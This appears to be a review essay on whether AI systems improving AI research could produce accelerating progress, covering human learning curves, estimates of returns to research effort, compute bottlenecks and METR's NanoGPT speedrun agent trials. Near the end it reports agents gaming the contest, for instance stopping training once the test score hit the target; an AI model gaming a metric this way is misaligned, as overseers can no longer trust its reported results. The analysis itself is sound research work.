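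log-odds of a correct answer = starting level + learning rate × earlier practice opportunities

Students in the lower half typically began at about 55 percent correct and those in the upper half at about 75 percent, but they improved at similar rates, typically by about 0.1 log-odds, or 2.5 percentage points, per opportunity. An opportunity was one attempt at a task that used the skill, with help or feedback after mistakes.

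Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* that a student at the 25th percentile for starting level needed about 13 practice opportunities to reach 80 percent accuracy, while one at the 75th percentile needed about 4. Among students with the same starting level, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile for learning rate reduced the number only from 8 to 7. The gap between quickly and slowly learned skills was about seven times as large as the gap between quick and slow learners.

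Even so, the differences between students are not negligible. The typical learning rate was 0.09 log-odds per opportunity, and the rates of the middle half of students spanned 0.018. A student near the top of that range therefore learned about a fifth faster than one near the bottom. The faster student reaches a nearby target only one attempt sooner, but would reach a distant one many attempts sooner.

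Log-odds have the same problem as Elo ratings. If two students each gain 0.1 log-odds, the one who starts at 55 percent accuracy gains 2.5 percentage points and the one who starts at 75 percent gains 1.8. Neither scale measures the efficiency that the research equation requires.

### Re-analyses of the learning rates

Two later studies found the same pattern in new data. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024), who work for the company that makes the software they studied, replicated it with more than 15,000 students in six mathematics topics. The differences in learning rate were again small in absolute terms. In the topic with the widest spread, though, the learning rates of the middle half of students spanned 0.118 log-odds, about a quarter of the average rate of 0.45.

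Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale*, studied 7,161 users of their company's software, which uses language models to write the exercises. The middle half of students needed between 2.8 and 12.2 practice opportunities to reach 80 percent when only starting level varied, but between 7.0 and 8.3 when only learning rate varied.

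Part of this similarity may come from the statistical method, which pulls estimates for students with few answers towards the overall average. Lee and colleagues found that this made little difference in a dataset with a median of 1,787 observations per student, but greatly narrowed the spread of estimates in one with a median of seven. The typical student in Beauchesne and colleagues' data practised only three skills, so students' learning rates may look more alike than they are.

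Another problem, identified by Lee and colleagues, is that students do very different amounts of practice. Some software moves students on as soon as they have mastered a skill, so the longest records can come from students who are stuck. In one online college course, 16 percent of the practice sequences contained 80 percent of the observations. If learning slows with practice, a straight line fitted to 300 attempts will also be flatter than one fitted to the first ten.

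To test how much this mattered, Lee and colleagues refitted the same model using only each student's first ten attempts at each skill, which they could do for 20 datasets. The spread in starting levels barely changed, but the spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118 percent. The typical learning rate also rose, from 0.088 to 0.126 log-odds per opportunity. Lee and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that students learn at very different rates, since the first ten attempts aren't necessarily the right sample either. But it does make the original finding weak evidence that all students learn equally fast.

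Neither version directly tests whether a student's own progress makes later learning easier, because a straight line gives each student a constant learning rate on each skill. Students learned faster in their first ten attempts, which suggests that the rate on the log-odds scale falls with practice, as it does on most practice curves.

### Help from the same field and from a neighbouring one

A study of college chemistry addresses the question more directly by examining which kinds of prior knowledge go with faster learning. In *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, Koedinger, Blaser and colleagues (2025) followed 183 students in one semester and 279 in the next. Three instructors rated how much mathematics each chemistry skill required. The researchers used these ratings to estimate each student's preparation in mathematics from how much worse the student did at first on the more mathematical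 topics, and in chemistry from how well the student did at first when no mathematics was involved.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of learning rate with chemistry preparation | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Correlation of learning rate with mathematical preparation | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| Learning rate, lower half in chemistry preparation | 0.062 | 0.089 |
| Learning rate, upper half in chemistry preparation | 0.070 | 0.099 |

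Students who knew more chemistry learned chemistry 11 to 13 percent faster, but knowing more mathematics made no detectable difference to how fast they learned it. Mathematics clearly mattered for initial performance, since the typical student in the first group began at 76 percent correct on topics without mathematics and 36 percent on the most mathematical ones.

Both results have alternative explanations. Koedinger and colleagues suggest that better-prepared students may have been relearning the chemistry, in which case they benefited from memory rather than from a greater ability to learn. The software also helped with the mathematics whenever students needed it, which could have hidden an advantage that students who were good at mathematics would have had with a textbook.

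Better-prepared students also practised more. In the first group, a student at the 75th percentile in mathematical preparation did about 1,570 exercises, compared with about 1,300 at the 25th. The second group showed a similar gap. If preparation caused the difference, it increased students' effort by about a fifth but barely changed how much they learned from each exercise. This would be a feedback loop through effort, like the one in which better AI supplies more research labour, although here the effect is much weaker than one-for-one.

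### How far learning transfers

Animals can learn how to learn a particular kind of problem. In the 1940s, the psychologist Harry Harlow gave monkeys a long series of puzzles in which one of two objects hid some food. After several trials with the same pair, he replaced both objects. At first the monkeys learned each new pair slowly. After hundreds of pairs, they usually chose correctly from the second trial onwards, having learned from the first which object hid the food. Harlow called this ability a learning set.

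Harlow's monkeys passed a version of Sunehag's test, since each comparable new problem took them less work. But a learner whose first choice is a guess needs at least one trial. Sunehag proves a similar limit in general. If an improvement of fixed size takes w steps at first, and every improvement takes at least one step, the work can fall at most w − 1 times. After that, recursive gain has to come from larger improvements or a different kind of problem.

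Psychologists have found little evidence of far transfer, in which training in one area improves performance in a distant one. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined the results of many experiments on chess lessons, music lessons and memory training, and looked for gains in general ability or school performance. The average gains were small, and they were close to zero in experiments where the comparison group also did something new and engaging. In trials of brain-training games, people got much better at the games and sometimes at similar tests, but rarely at reasoning in general.

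These experiments provide good evidence that narrow practice doesn't make people better learners in general. They are less informative about broad tools such as reading, because nearly all the participants could already read. Someone who learns to read can then learn chemistry, law and cookery from books, which is a form of transfer. Schooling also raises test scores on material that schools don't teach directly, though by less than on material they do teach. Human learning therefore seems to compound modestly within a field and very little between distant fields, except where one field supplies a tool that the other uses.

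The lack of far transfer is not a strong objection to recursive self-improvement, because an AI system that gets better at AI research is improving within the field that produces its successor. It matters more for a system that improves at something else, such as chess or protein design, unless the new skill is also a tool for research, as programming is. Within a field, the human evidence suggests that feedback is positive but less than proportional. The chemistry students who knew more learned slightly faster, and the more skilled workers gained more from a better employer, though not in proportion to their skill. Taken at face value, this matches an α below 1 for a single learner whose hours in a day are fixed.

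## Returns to research effort estimated from algorithmic progress

Most of the human learning curves imply a return below the threshold of 1. Estimating a comparable figure for AI research requires the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort, and nobody observes either directly.

A new AI model usually outperforms an older one partly because its developer trained it with more compute, and partly because the developer had better algorithms and data. Researchers estimate how much of the improvement came from the extra compute and count the rest as algorithmic progress. Economists measure an economy's productivity in a similar way, as the growth left over after they account for labour and capital.

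*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) applies this method to 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Ten times as much training compute raised a model's log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. Models from the last nine months of the data also scored higher than models from the first year with the same compute and the same kind of developer. Matching that gain through compute alone would have taken 7.5 times as much, so algorithmic efficiency rose 7.5-fold between the two periods. Their midpoints are about 20 months apart, so the rate was about 3.5-fold a year.

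Another method tracks the least compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. In the same data, the compute needed to score 15 percent, after a correction for guessing, fell 50-fold among major developers and about 8,000-fold when small developers are included. A few unusual models can dominate such a comparison. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026), by Anson Ho, gives the extreme example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, efficiency would rise about 240-million-fold (5^12) in a year.

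Differences between developers cause problems for both methods. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times as much. Even within one company, the most efficient tenth of models got at least 41 times as much out of compute as the least efficient tenth. Researchers who assume that all developers are equally efficient at any given date can therefore mistake a change in who is releasing models for a change in the technology. Ho reports a similar criticism of one of his own papers, that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than the paper estimated.

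### Estimates of the rate of progress

The most widely used estimate of algorithmic progress comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who studied pre-training, the first phase of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. They found that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy fell by about two thirds each year. Other estimates cover different periods and kinds of progress.

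In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) measured capability by time horizon, the length of software task an AI agent completes half the time. They compared small and large models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share the same algorithms, to see how much compute alone adds. From this they estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues treat this figure as covering all of AI training, while Ho classes it as mostly pre-training. Developers publish little about the compute they use for post-training, the later phases that teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length.

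*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimates algorithmic progress at about 6-fold a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues instead ran experiments with old and new training methods, and found that the gain from the newer methods depends on the amount of compute.

| Source | What it covers | Growth in efficiency per year |
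|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 3× (1.5× to 64×) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon of AI agents, 2019–2025 | 3.5× |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro scores, 2022–2025 | about 3.5× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Many benchmarks combined, mostly pre-training | 6× (2× to 50×) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | at most 1.5× |
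| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Ho's own guess | All training, including post-training | 10× (2× to 50×) |

The rate for small models follows from a total gain of less than 100-fold over 11 years. For the largest models, Cunningham and colleagues quote 2.5-fold a year, slightly above the 2.1-fold in the current version of the paper. Ho's figure of 10 is a personal judgement that includes an allowance for post-training, and he says it might change from day to day. Together, the estimates are much stronger evidence that progress is rapid than they are for any particular rate.

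### From growth rates to a return

The denominator of r is the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues calculate it as an average of the growth rates of the inputs, weighted by how much companies spend on each. Suppose that a third of research spending goes to salaries and the rest to compute. If the number of researchers grows 2.5-fold a year and compute 3.3-fold, which are typical of the estimates they collect, the growth rate of effort is

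⅓ · ln 2.5 + ⅔ · ln 3.3 ≈ 1.10

Research effort roughly triples each year, so its logarithmic growth rate is about ln 3. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, then r, the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort, is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1, which is the value Cunningham and colleagues use.

The estimate of r depends heavily on which estimate of progress is used. With effort still tripling, Ho's 10-fold growth gives an r of 2.1, the 2.1-fold growth for the largest models gives 0.68, and the 1.5-fold growth for small models gives 0.37. The growth rate of effort may also have changed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues keep the older growth rate because their efficiency figure also predates this change.

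As with an experience curve fitted to smooth data, this ratio would be the same even if effort had caused none of the progress.

### Returns in other kinds of research

Ideas have become harder to find in nearly every field that Bloom and colleagues examined, but at very different rates. Their data on chip density imply an r of about 5. For the American economy as a whole, they found that research effort has to double about every 13 years to keep growth constant. That corresponds to a β of about 3 and, with λ = 1, an r of about 0.3.

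Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collects estimates for computing, many of them from Epoch AI.

| Field | Return to research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, use of training data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
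| Algorithms in general | about 4 |
| Graphics chips, 2006–2022 | about 5 |

The image-recognition estimate has a 90 percent range of 0.8 to 2.4. It measures effort by the number of researchers and leaves out their compute. The figure for algorithms in general is even rougher. It is the median yearly improvement, 28 percent, divided by the 7 percent yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, although most programmers don't develop new algorithms.

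Eth and Davidson estimate the return for AI software at between 1 and 4, after allowing for post-training and new capabilities. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 if the amount of hardware stays fixed.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, turns this into a more specific estimate for a future in which AI does all the research. The estimate starts from image recognition.

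| Adjustment | Estimate after it |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training produces more capable researchers, as well as more of them | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't find algorithms for ever-larger hardware | 1.7 |
| The easiest improvements run out by about 2030 | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden's final estimate is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They put the chance that progress would accelerate at first at about 60 percent.

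Their figure differs from r in the research equation. It counts only research labour and holds compute fixed, which halves the return in their model. It also includes the extra research that a more capable system can do. It therefore measures the strength of the whole feedback loop, which Cunningham and colleagues split into three factors.

The estimate of 1.2 depends more on the adjustments than on the data. The doubling in the second row is based on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and on studies of differences in human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Without it, the remaining steps would give about 0.6, and progress would slow down. The estimate is useful for identifying what would have to be true for progress to accelerate, but it is only weak evidence that the true value is above 1.

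### Comparison with the experience curve

An r of 1 is about three times the learning exponent of 0.32 on Wright's curve for aircraft.

One possible explanation is that research has better returns than repetition. An aircraft factory mostly built a fixed design, while AI researchers can change the design, the training method and the data. But research does not guarantee a high return, since the return to research across the whole American economy is about the same as Wright's figure for aircraft. The gap in returns between the economy and computer chips is also much larger than the gap between aircraft and AI.

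AI research may also have higher returns because it is young. If researchers find the easiest improvements first, r should fall as the field matures. Eth and Davidson expect this to happen eventually, because there must be some limit to what a fixed amount of hardware can do. They see no reason to expect that limit to be just above human ability, since people still gain from specialisation and larger populations.

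The third possibility is that the estimate of r is too high. If research effort triples every year and the true return is 0.32, efficiency should grow by a factor of 3^0.32, or about 1.4, each year. That rate is far below most estimates of algorithmic progress, but close to what Gundlach and colleagues found for small models. Whether AI research has better returns than aircraft production therefore depends largely on how we interpret the gains that appear only in large models.

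### What counts as effort and as an algorithm

Researchers measure effort with rough proxies. Headcounts at AI companies include sales and operations staff, and the number of published papers misses work that companies keep secret. Ideas also move between fields, so counting only language researchers leaves out some of the work that improved language models. For example, language models use residual connections, which help signals pass through networks with many layers and came from research on image recognition.

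The effect of these omissions on r depends on how fast the missing effort grew. University research probably grew more slowly than research at the leading AI companies, so including it would lower the growth rate of effort and raise r. Companies also now pay billions of dollars for training data and practice environments for AI agents. If this spending grew faster than the inputs that analysts count, the true r is lower than estimated.

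Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, argues that "algorithmic progress", the usual name for progress beyond compute, is misleading because most of it comes from better data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered text and to text that other models write for a specific purpose. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), compared changes in models with changes in data. The model changes were the designs and training methods introduced between GPT-2 and OLMo-2, a recent open model. The data change was the move from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens (word fragments), to much larger collections that developers filter with trained classifiers. They found that data accounted for most of the progress, but they warn against concluding that work on the models mattered little.

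Better data improves efficiency if it lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute, but the measured gain can leave out the compute used to produce the data. In distillation, a small model learns from the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. This is a gain of more than 30-fold if the compute used to train the larger model isn't counted. A project at the limit of AI capability has no larger model to learn from, so it can't rely on this kind of gain.

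Cunningham and colleagues distinguish filtering existing text, which seems to be a one-time improvement, from building new practice environments, which AI systems might automate. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) addresses the worry that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow an acceleration but not prevent it. If so, data is better treated as a form of research effort than as a fixed obstacle, and it belongs in the denominator of r.

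### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed modern improvements from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. All the improvements they tested, including the move to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, together gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying their separate effects gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for techniques they did not test, the total stayed below 100-fold.

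They then varied the size of the models. An LSTM (an older type of network) needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If this gap keeps widening at the same rate, it reaches 352-fold at 2023 compute budgets. Multiplying that by 3.7 for a better balance between model size and data, and by 2.6 for everything else, gives a total of about 3,360.

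Two changes therefore explain 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Once researchers had made them, measured efficiency could keep rising without any new discovery, just because companies trained larger models. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with increasingly large Transformers that use mixture of experts, a technique that activates only part of a network at a time. These models' efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM but stays at a constant factor of two relative to an ordinary Transformer.

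In the research equation, such gains look like a high return to research effort. But a project with fixed compute would not get them, so its r would be lower. Davidson and Houlden already allow for this by multiplying their estimate by 9/16, or 0.56, a factor based on two measurements of image recognition. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest a similar reduction, since on a logarithmic scale, growth of 1.5-fold a year is about 55 percent as fast as growth of 2.1-fold a year.

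The evidence about large models is extrapolated from smaller ones. Ho notes that the experiments used at most 10^18 computing operations, and fewer than 10^17 for LSTMs, while the conclusions concern models trained with up to 10^23. He also notes that AI capabilities improved in the year before his article although training compute grew little, which better data explains more easily. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that efficiency gains are the same at every scale because its data are too sparse to test this.

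The results of Mertens and colleagues also suggest that compute accounts for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, while better techniques matter more for making small models capable. The best model at the end of their data, GPT-4.5, used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute as the best one at the start, Llama 2 70B.

Cunningham and colleagues reply to the scale argument by suggesting that researchers may have found algorithms that work best in large models because companies were building large models. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university groups already do. This is plausible, but it weakens the historical estimates of r in another way, because they would then describe a different kind of search from the one researchers would do with fixed compute.

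### Whether compute limits research

Researchers also need compute for experiments. If AI supplies a million extra researchers but no extra chips, most of those researchers may have to wait for compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025) analyse this constraint in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* using the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute in research.

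| Substitution between labour and compute | Condition for acceleration |
|---|---|
| Easy (σ above 1) | r > 1 |
| Intermediate (σ = 1) | r × labour's share of research > 1 |
| Hard (σ below 1) | β below 0: ideas get easier to find |

If substitution is hard, extra labour eventually adds nothing, so progress does not accelerate even when r is high. A β below 0 would mean that a fixed team of human researchers could already make progress accelerate, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

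Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to researchers, the companies used much more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, so labour and compute look like good substitutes. But the largest models also grew over this period, and research on them may require experiments of similar size. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of experiments of that size a company could run, σ fell to −0.10. σ can't be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

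The data don't show which of the two results is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they acknowledge that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. The one-third ratio is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs.

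The correction is large in the intermediate case. If researchers' salaries make up a third of research spending, an r of 1 becomes an effective return of 0.33, about the same as Wright's exponent, and acceleration would require an r above 3. The estimate of 1.4 for image recognition would fall to 0.47, and even Ho's 10-fold growth would give only 0.7.

Eth and Davidson give several reasons why the limit might be weaker than this. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers with plenty of time could check designs for mistakes, choose experiments more carefully and stop unpromising ones early.

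The benefit of making experiments more efficient depends on how large they need to be. Whitfill and Wu note that a better algorithm improves the efficiency of experiments and of the next full-sized model by the same amount. If useful experiments must be nearly as large as the best model, a company can't run more of them than before. It could run more only if researchers got better at using small models to predict how large ones will perform.

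Whitfill and colleagues consider what happens if compute is the only input that matters. This assumption rules out acceleration through software alone. They find that halving the growth of compute would then halve the growth of time horizons. Using OpenAI's own projections of its spending, they forecast that AI agents would reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the earlier trend implies.

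An experiment could settle more of this than further analysis of the same records. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, possibly with AI agents supplying the labour to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Ho suggests testing the scale argument by running experiments like Gundlach and colleagues' with much more compute.

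### A calibration of the feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues combine their estimates in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

r × (rise in research effort per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1

The 6.5 is the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency. With r = 1, research effort must rise by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, for each ECI point. Switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, a gain of one point, would therefore have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

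To estimate the actual rise, they use the 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8, because studies from the time of Sonnet's release did not clearly show that AI sped up engineering. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this gives

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9 percent per point. The product of the three factors is then about 0.56, well below 1. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, productivity would have had to rise about 12-fold.

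This doesn't conflict with Davidson and Houlden's 1.2, because that figure applies to research that AI has fully automated, while the calibration applies to research in which people still do part of the work.

The conclusion is sensitive to r. In the table, effort always grows threefold a year, and only the growth of algorithmic efficiency varies.

| Growth in efficiency per year | Return r | Rise in effort needed per ECI point | Would 9% be enough? |
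|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0.37 | 42% | No |
| 2.1× | 0.68 | 23% | No |
| 3× | 1.0 | 15% | No |
| 6× | 1.6 | 9.4% | No, but only just |
| 10× | 2.1 | 7.3% | Yes |

With Ho's best guess for efficiency, the same calculation implies that self-sustaining acceleration has already begun. That seems unlikely, mainly because the 9 percent figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain behind it is very likely an overestimate. The gain was reported by users of Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points come from a different model. It also describes people's work, and research depends on compute too. If the true gain were twofold, effort would have risen by only 4.3 percent per point, and r would have to be about 3.6 for acceleration to be self-sustaining.

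The recent rise in productivity could also be faster than the average over all 16 points. If productivity stayed flat over the first eight points and quadrupled over the next eight, the recent rise would be 17 percent per point, above the threshold for r = 1. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to grow with capability, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that the feedback is probably too weak for self-sustaining acceleration now but is getting stronger, and they don't rule out acceleration in the near future.

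### Narrow and broad capability

The calibration uses one index for all AI capabilities, but the feedback loop depends only on those that help AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capability, which improves algorithms, from broad capability, which produces economic value. AI could quickly get better at speeding up training code while improving only slowly at running a business or treating patients.

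Suppose each 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency makes further improvement 1.2 percent faster, so efficiency accelerates. If each 1 percent rise also makes broad capability 0.3 percent less responsive to efficiency, the total is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. This is below 1, so broad capability does not accelerate.

AI research could accelerate more than other fields because algorithms are relatively easy to test. Researchers can quickly measure whether a program trains a model faster, whereas the results of a business decision may take years to appear and depend on many other things. Mathematics and much of programming are also easy to check, so a narrow acceleration could produce important results outside AI research. It could become broad if AI researchers found a way for systems to learn new tasks from very few examples.

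The split also makes the ECI an uncertain guide to the feedback loop. If a company trained its models specifically for AI research, they could raise research effort considerably while improving little at most other work. Their general scores would barely change, so research effort would rise a lot per point.

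## What AI systems achieve when they do machine-learning research

The historical estimates of r mostly describe research by people. Several groups now give research tasks to AI agents, programs that use a language model to write code, run it and decide what to do next. Researchers can set an agent's budget, but they can't change the budgets of past research.

Suppose an agent makes a training program 10 percent faster for $100. That result shows a level of ability. If the same agent gets to 12 percent for $1,000, the two results give a slope, the amount that further effort adds. To measure the return to self-improvement, researchers would also need to compare the slopes of successive generations of AI and show that a steeper slope came from research the earlier generation had done.

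Many published results give only a level of performance. METR (2026) notes that evaluators often report the score at which an agent stops improving, which doesn't exist if the agent never stops. Evaluators can instead report the cost of reaching a fixed score, but only for agents that can reach it.

### People and agents on the same budget

RE-Bench, which Wijk and colleagues at METR published in 2024, gave human experts and AI agents the same seven research tasks. One task was to make chip code run faster, and another was to fine-tune a small language model. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

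Wijk and colleagues divided large time budgets into separate attempts and counted the best result, so the human score at 32 hours is the best of four attempts, not the product of 32 continuous hours. Part of the human slope therefore comes from differences between experts rather than learning, as with world records. The agents' scores came from 2024 models and are long out of date. The pattern of agents leading on small budgets and people leading on large ones has held up better.

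METR (2026) used the crossing point to define the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The measure stops working if agents' returns no longer fall faster than people's, because the two curves might then never cross.

METR tested AI systems on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

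To find the human slope, METR interviewed two prolific contributors. Six of their records had taken about 140 hours in total and saved 9.8 percent of the training time, or about 14 hours of work per 1 percent saved. METR also used a language model to estimate the effort behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. The model's estimates were too low for the six known cases, so METR scaled its estimates up by 58 percent. The combined result is about 16 hours of work per 1 percent saved, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

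That price barely changed as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In the research equation, a constant price per percentage gain means β is close to 0, so ideas did not get harder to find. The contributors said remaining ideas were scarcer but their tools and intuitions had improved. METR doubts the price would stay constant over a wider range.

These figures also give a learning exponent, b. METR's estimates imply about 330 hours of work before January 2025 and 1,650 hours by April 2026. Cumulative effort therefore rose fivefold while efficiency rose about 2.3-fold, so b averaged roughly 0.5. The slope on logarithmic axes climbed from about 0.2 to about 1.1, far above Wright's 0.32, as it must when each hour of work yields the same percentage gain. But the hours are largely a language model's guesses, and they leave out both the people who tried and never set a record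 and the work behind the research papers that contributors drew on. METR estimates that an original idea took about eight times as much effort per 1 percent gain in efficiency as a copied one.

METR then ran six models as agents, starting from a record of about 86 seconds set in March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a real improvement of about 1.5 percent, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1 percent.

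The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rest came from changes that were close to cheating, such as stopping training as soon as the test score reached the target. Most of the acceptable changes adjusted existing settings, which the maintainer called "mostly fiddling with knobs". One exception was a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by timing the steps of its own training runs.

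The horizons depend heavily on the human price, as METR's alternatives show.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The comparison also includes the agents' computing costs but not the people's. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of most agents' spending, partly because METR gave them constant access to 32 chips. The two contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records. A less wasteful setup would make the agents cheaper, but METR doubts it would make their total gains much larger.

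For the newer models, each doubling of spending added roughly the same amount of speed. An agent gained about as much from going from $2,000 to $4,000 as from going from $1,000 to $2,000, while people in this contest would have gained twice as much from the second increase as from the first. These slopes are within one generation of models. The slope also steepened between generations, as the horizon rose from zero for the older models to $3,300 for Opus 4.8. The experiment can't show how much of that rise came from AI systems' own research, because the newer models also had more training compute and more human work behind them.

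### Why an agent's gains level off

If an agent finds $1,000 worth of improvements, running it again won't find another $1,000 worth. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains this by comparing the agent to a robot that picks apples cheaply but can reach only the lower branches. Once the robot has cleared those branches, a second identical robot finds almost nothing.

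Let h be the share of possible improvements within the agent's reach. People spend x and find improvements of every kind at rate p. The agent spends y and finds the easier ones at rate q. The share still undiscovered is

h · e^(−px − qy) + (1 − h) · e^(−px)

The agent's spending appears only in the first term, so it cannot reduce the second. Suppose the agent can find 30 percent of improvements (h = 0.3) and finds them ten times as fast as a person does.

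| Spending | Share found by an agent alone | Share found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 26% | 18% |
| $4,000 | 29% | 33% |
| $10,000 | 30% | 63% |

The curves cross at about $3,400, which is this agent's expenditure horizon. With another $3,400, the agent would find only about 1 percent more. The cheapest plan is to stop using the agent earlier, after about $1,350, when people would find as much with another dollar as the agent would. By then the agent has found 22 percent of the improvements, which would have cost about $2,500 in human labour.

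In this model, the agent gives people a better starting point, but they still find the same fraction of the remaining improvements per dollar. Each new generation of AI therefore produces a one-time jump, after which progress returns to its old rate until an AI arrives that can take the research further. Most models of AI research instead assume that AI multiplies human productivity or replaces researchers outright, and both assumptions imply a lasting increase in the rate of progress.

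How much an agent improves on existing work also depends on who did that work. It can make easy improvements that humans left behind, unless another agent of the same kind has already made them. The NanoGPT runs started from code that included some AI-generated improvements, so they may understate how much the agents could improve purely human work.

Other evidence is also consistent with real but shallow gains. Cunningham and Shetty describe an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which an agent tried about 700 changes to a small training program over two days. About 20 helped, together cutting training time by about 11 percent. In the NanoGPT contest, two patches by AI systems cut training time by about 1 percent each, while Muon, a training method that people invented for the contest, cut it by 21 percent. Developers have since used Muon to train models with up to a trillion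 parameters.

Cunningham and Shetty's rough estimates of an agent's reach in March 2026 range from a week to a month of professional work. Their model leaves out agents that help people instead of working alone. They also assume that a human discovery never brings new improvements within an agent's reach. In practice, a new training method often needs new settings, which agents are good at finding, so steady human discovery could keep supplying agents with work.

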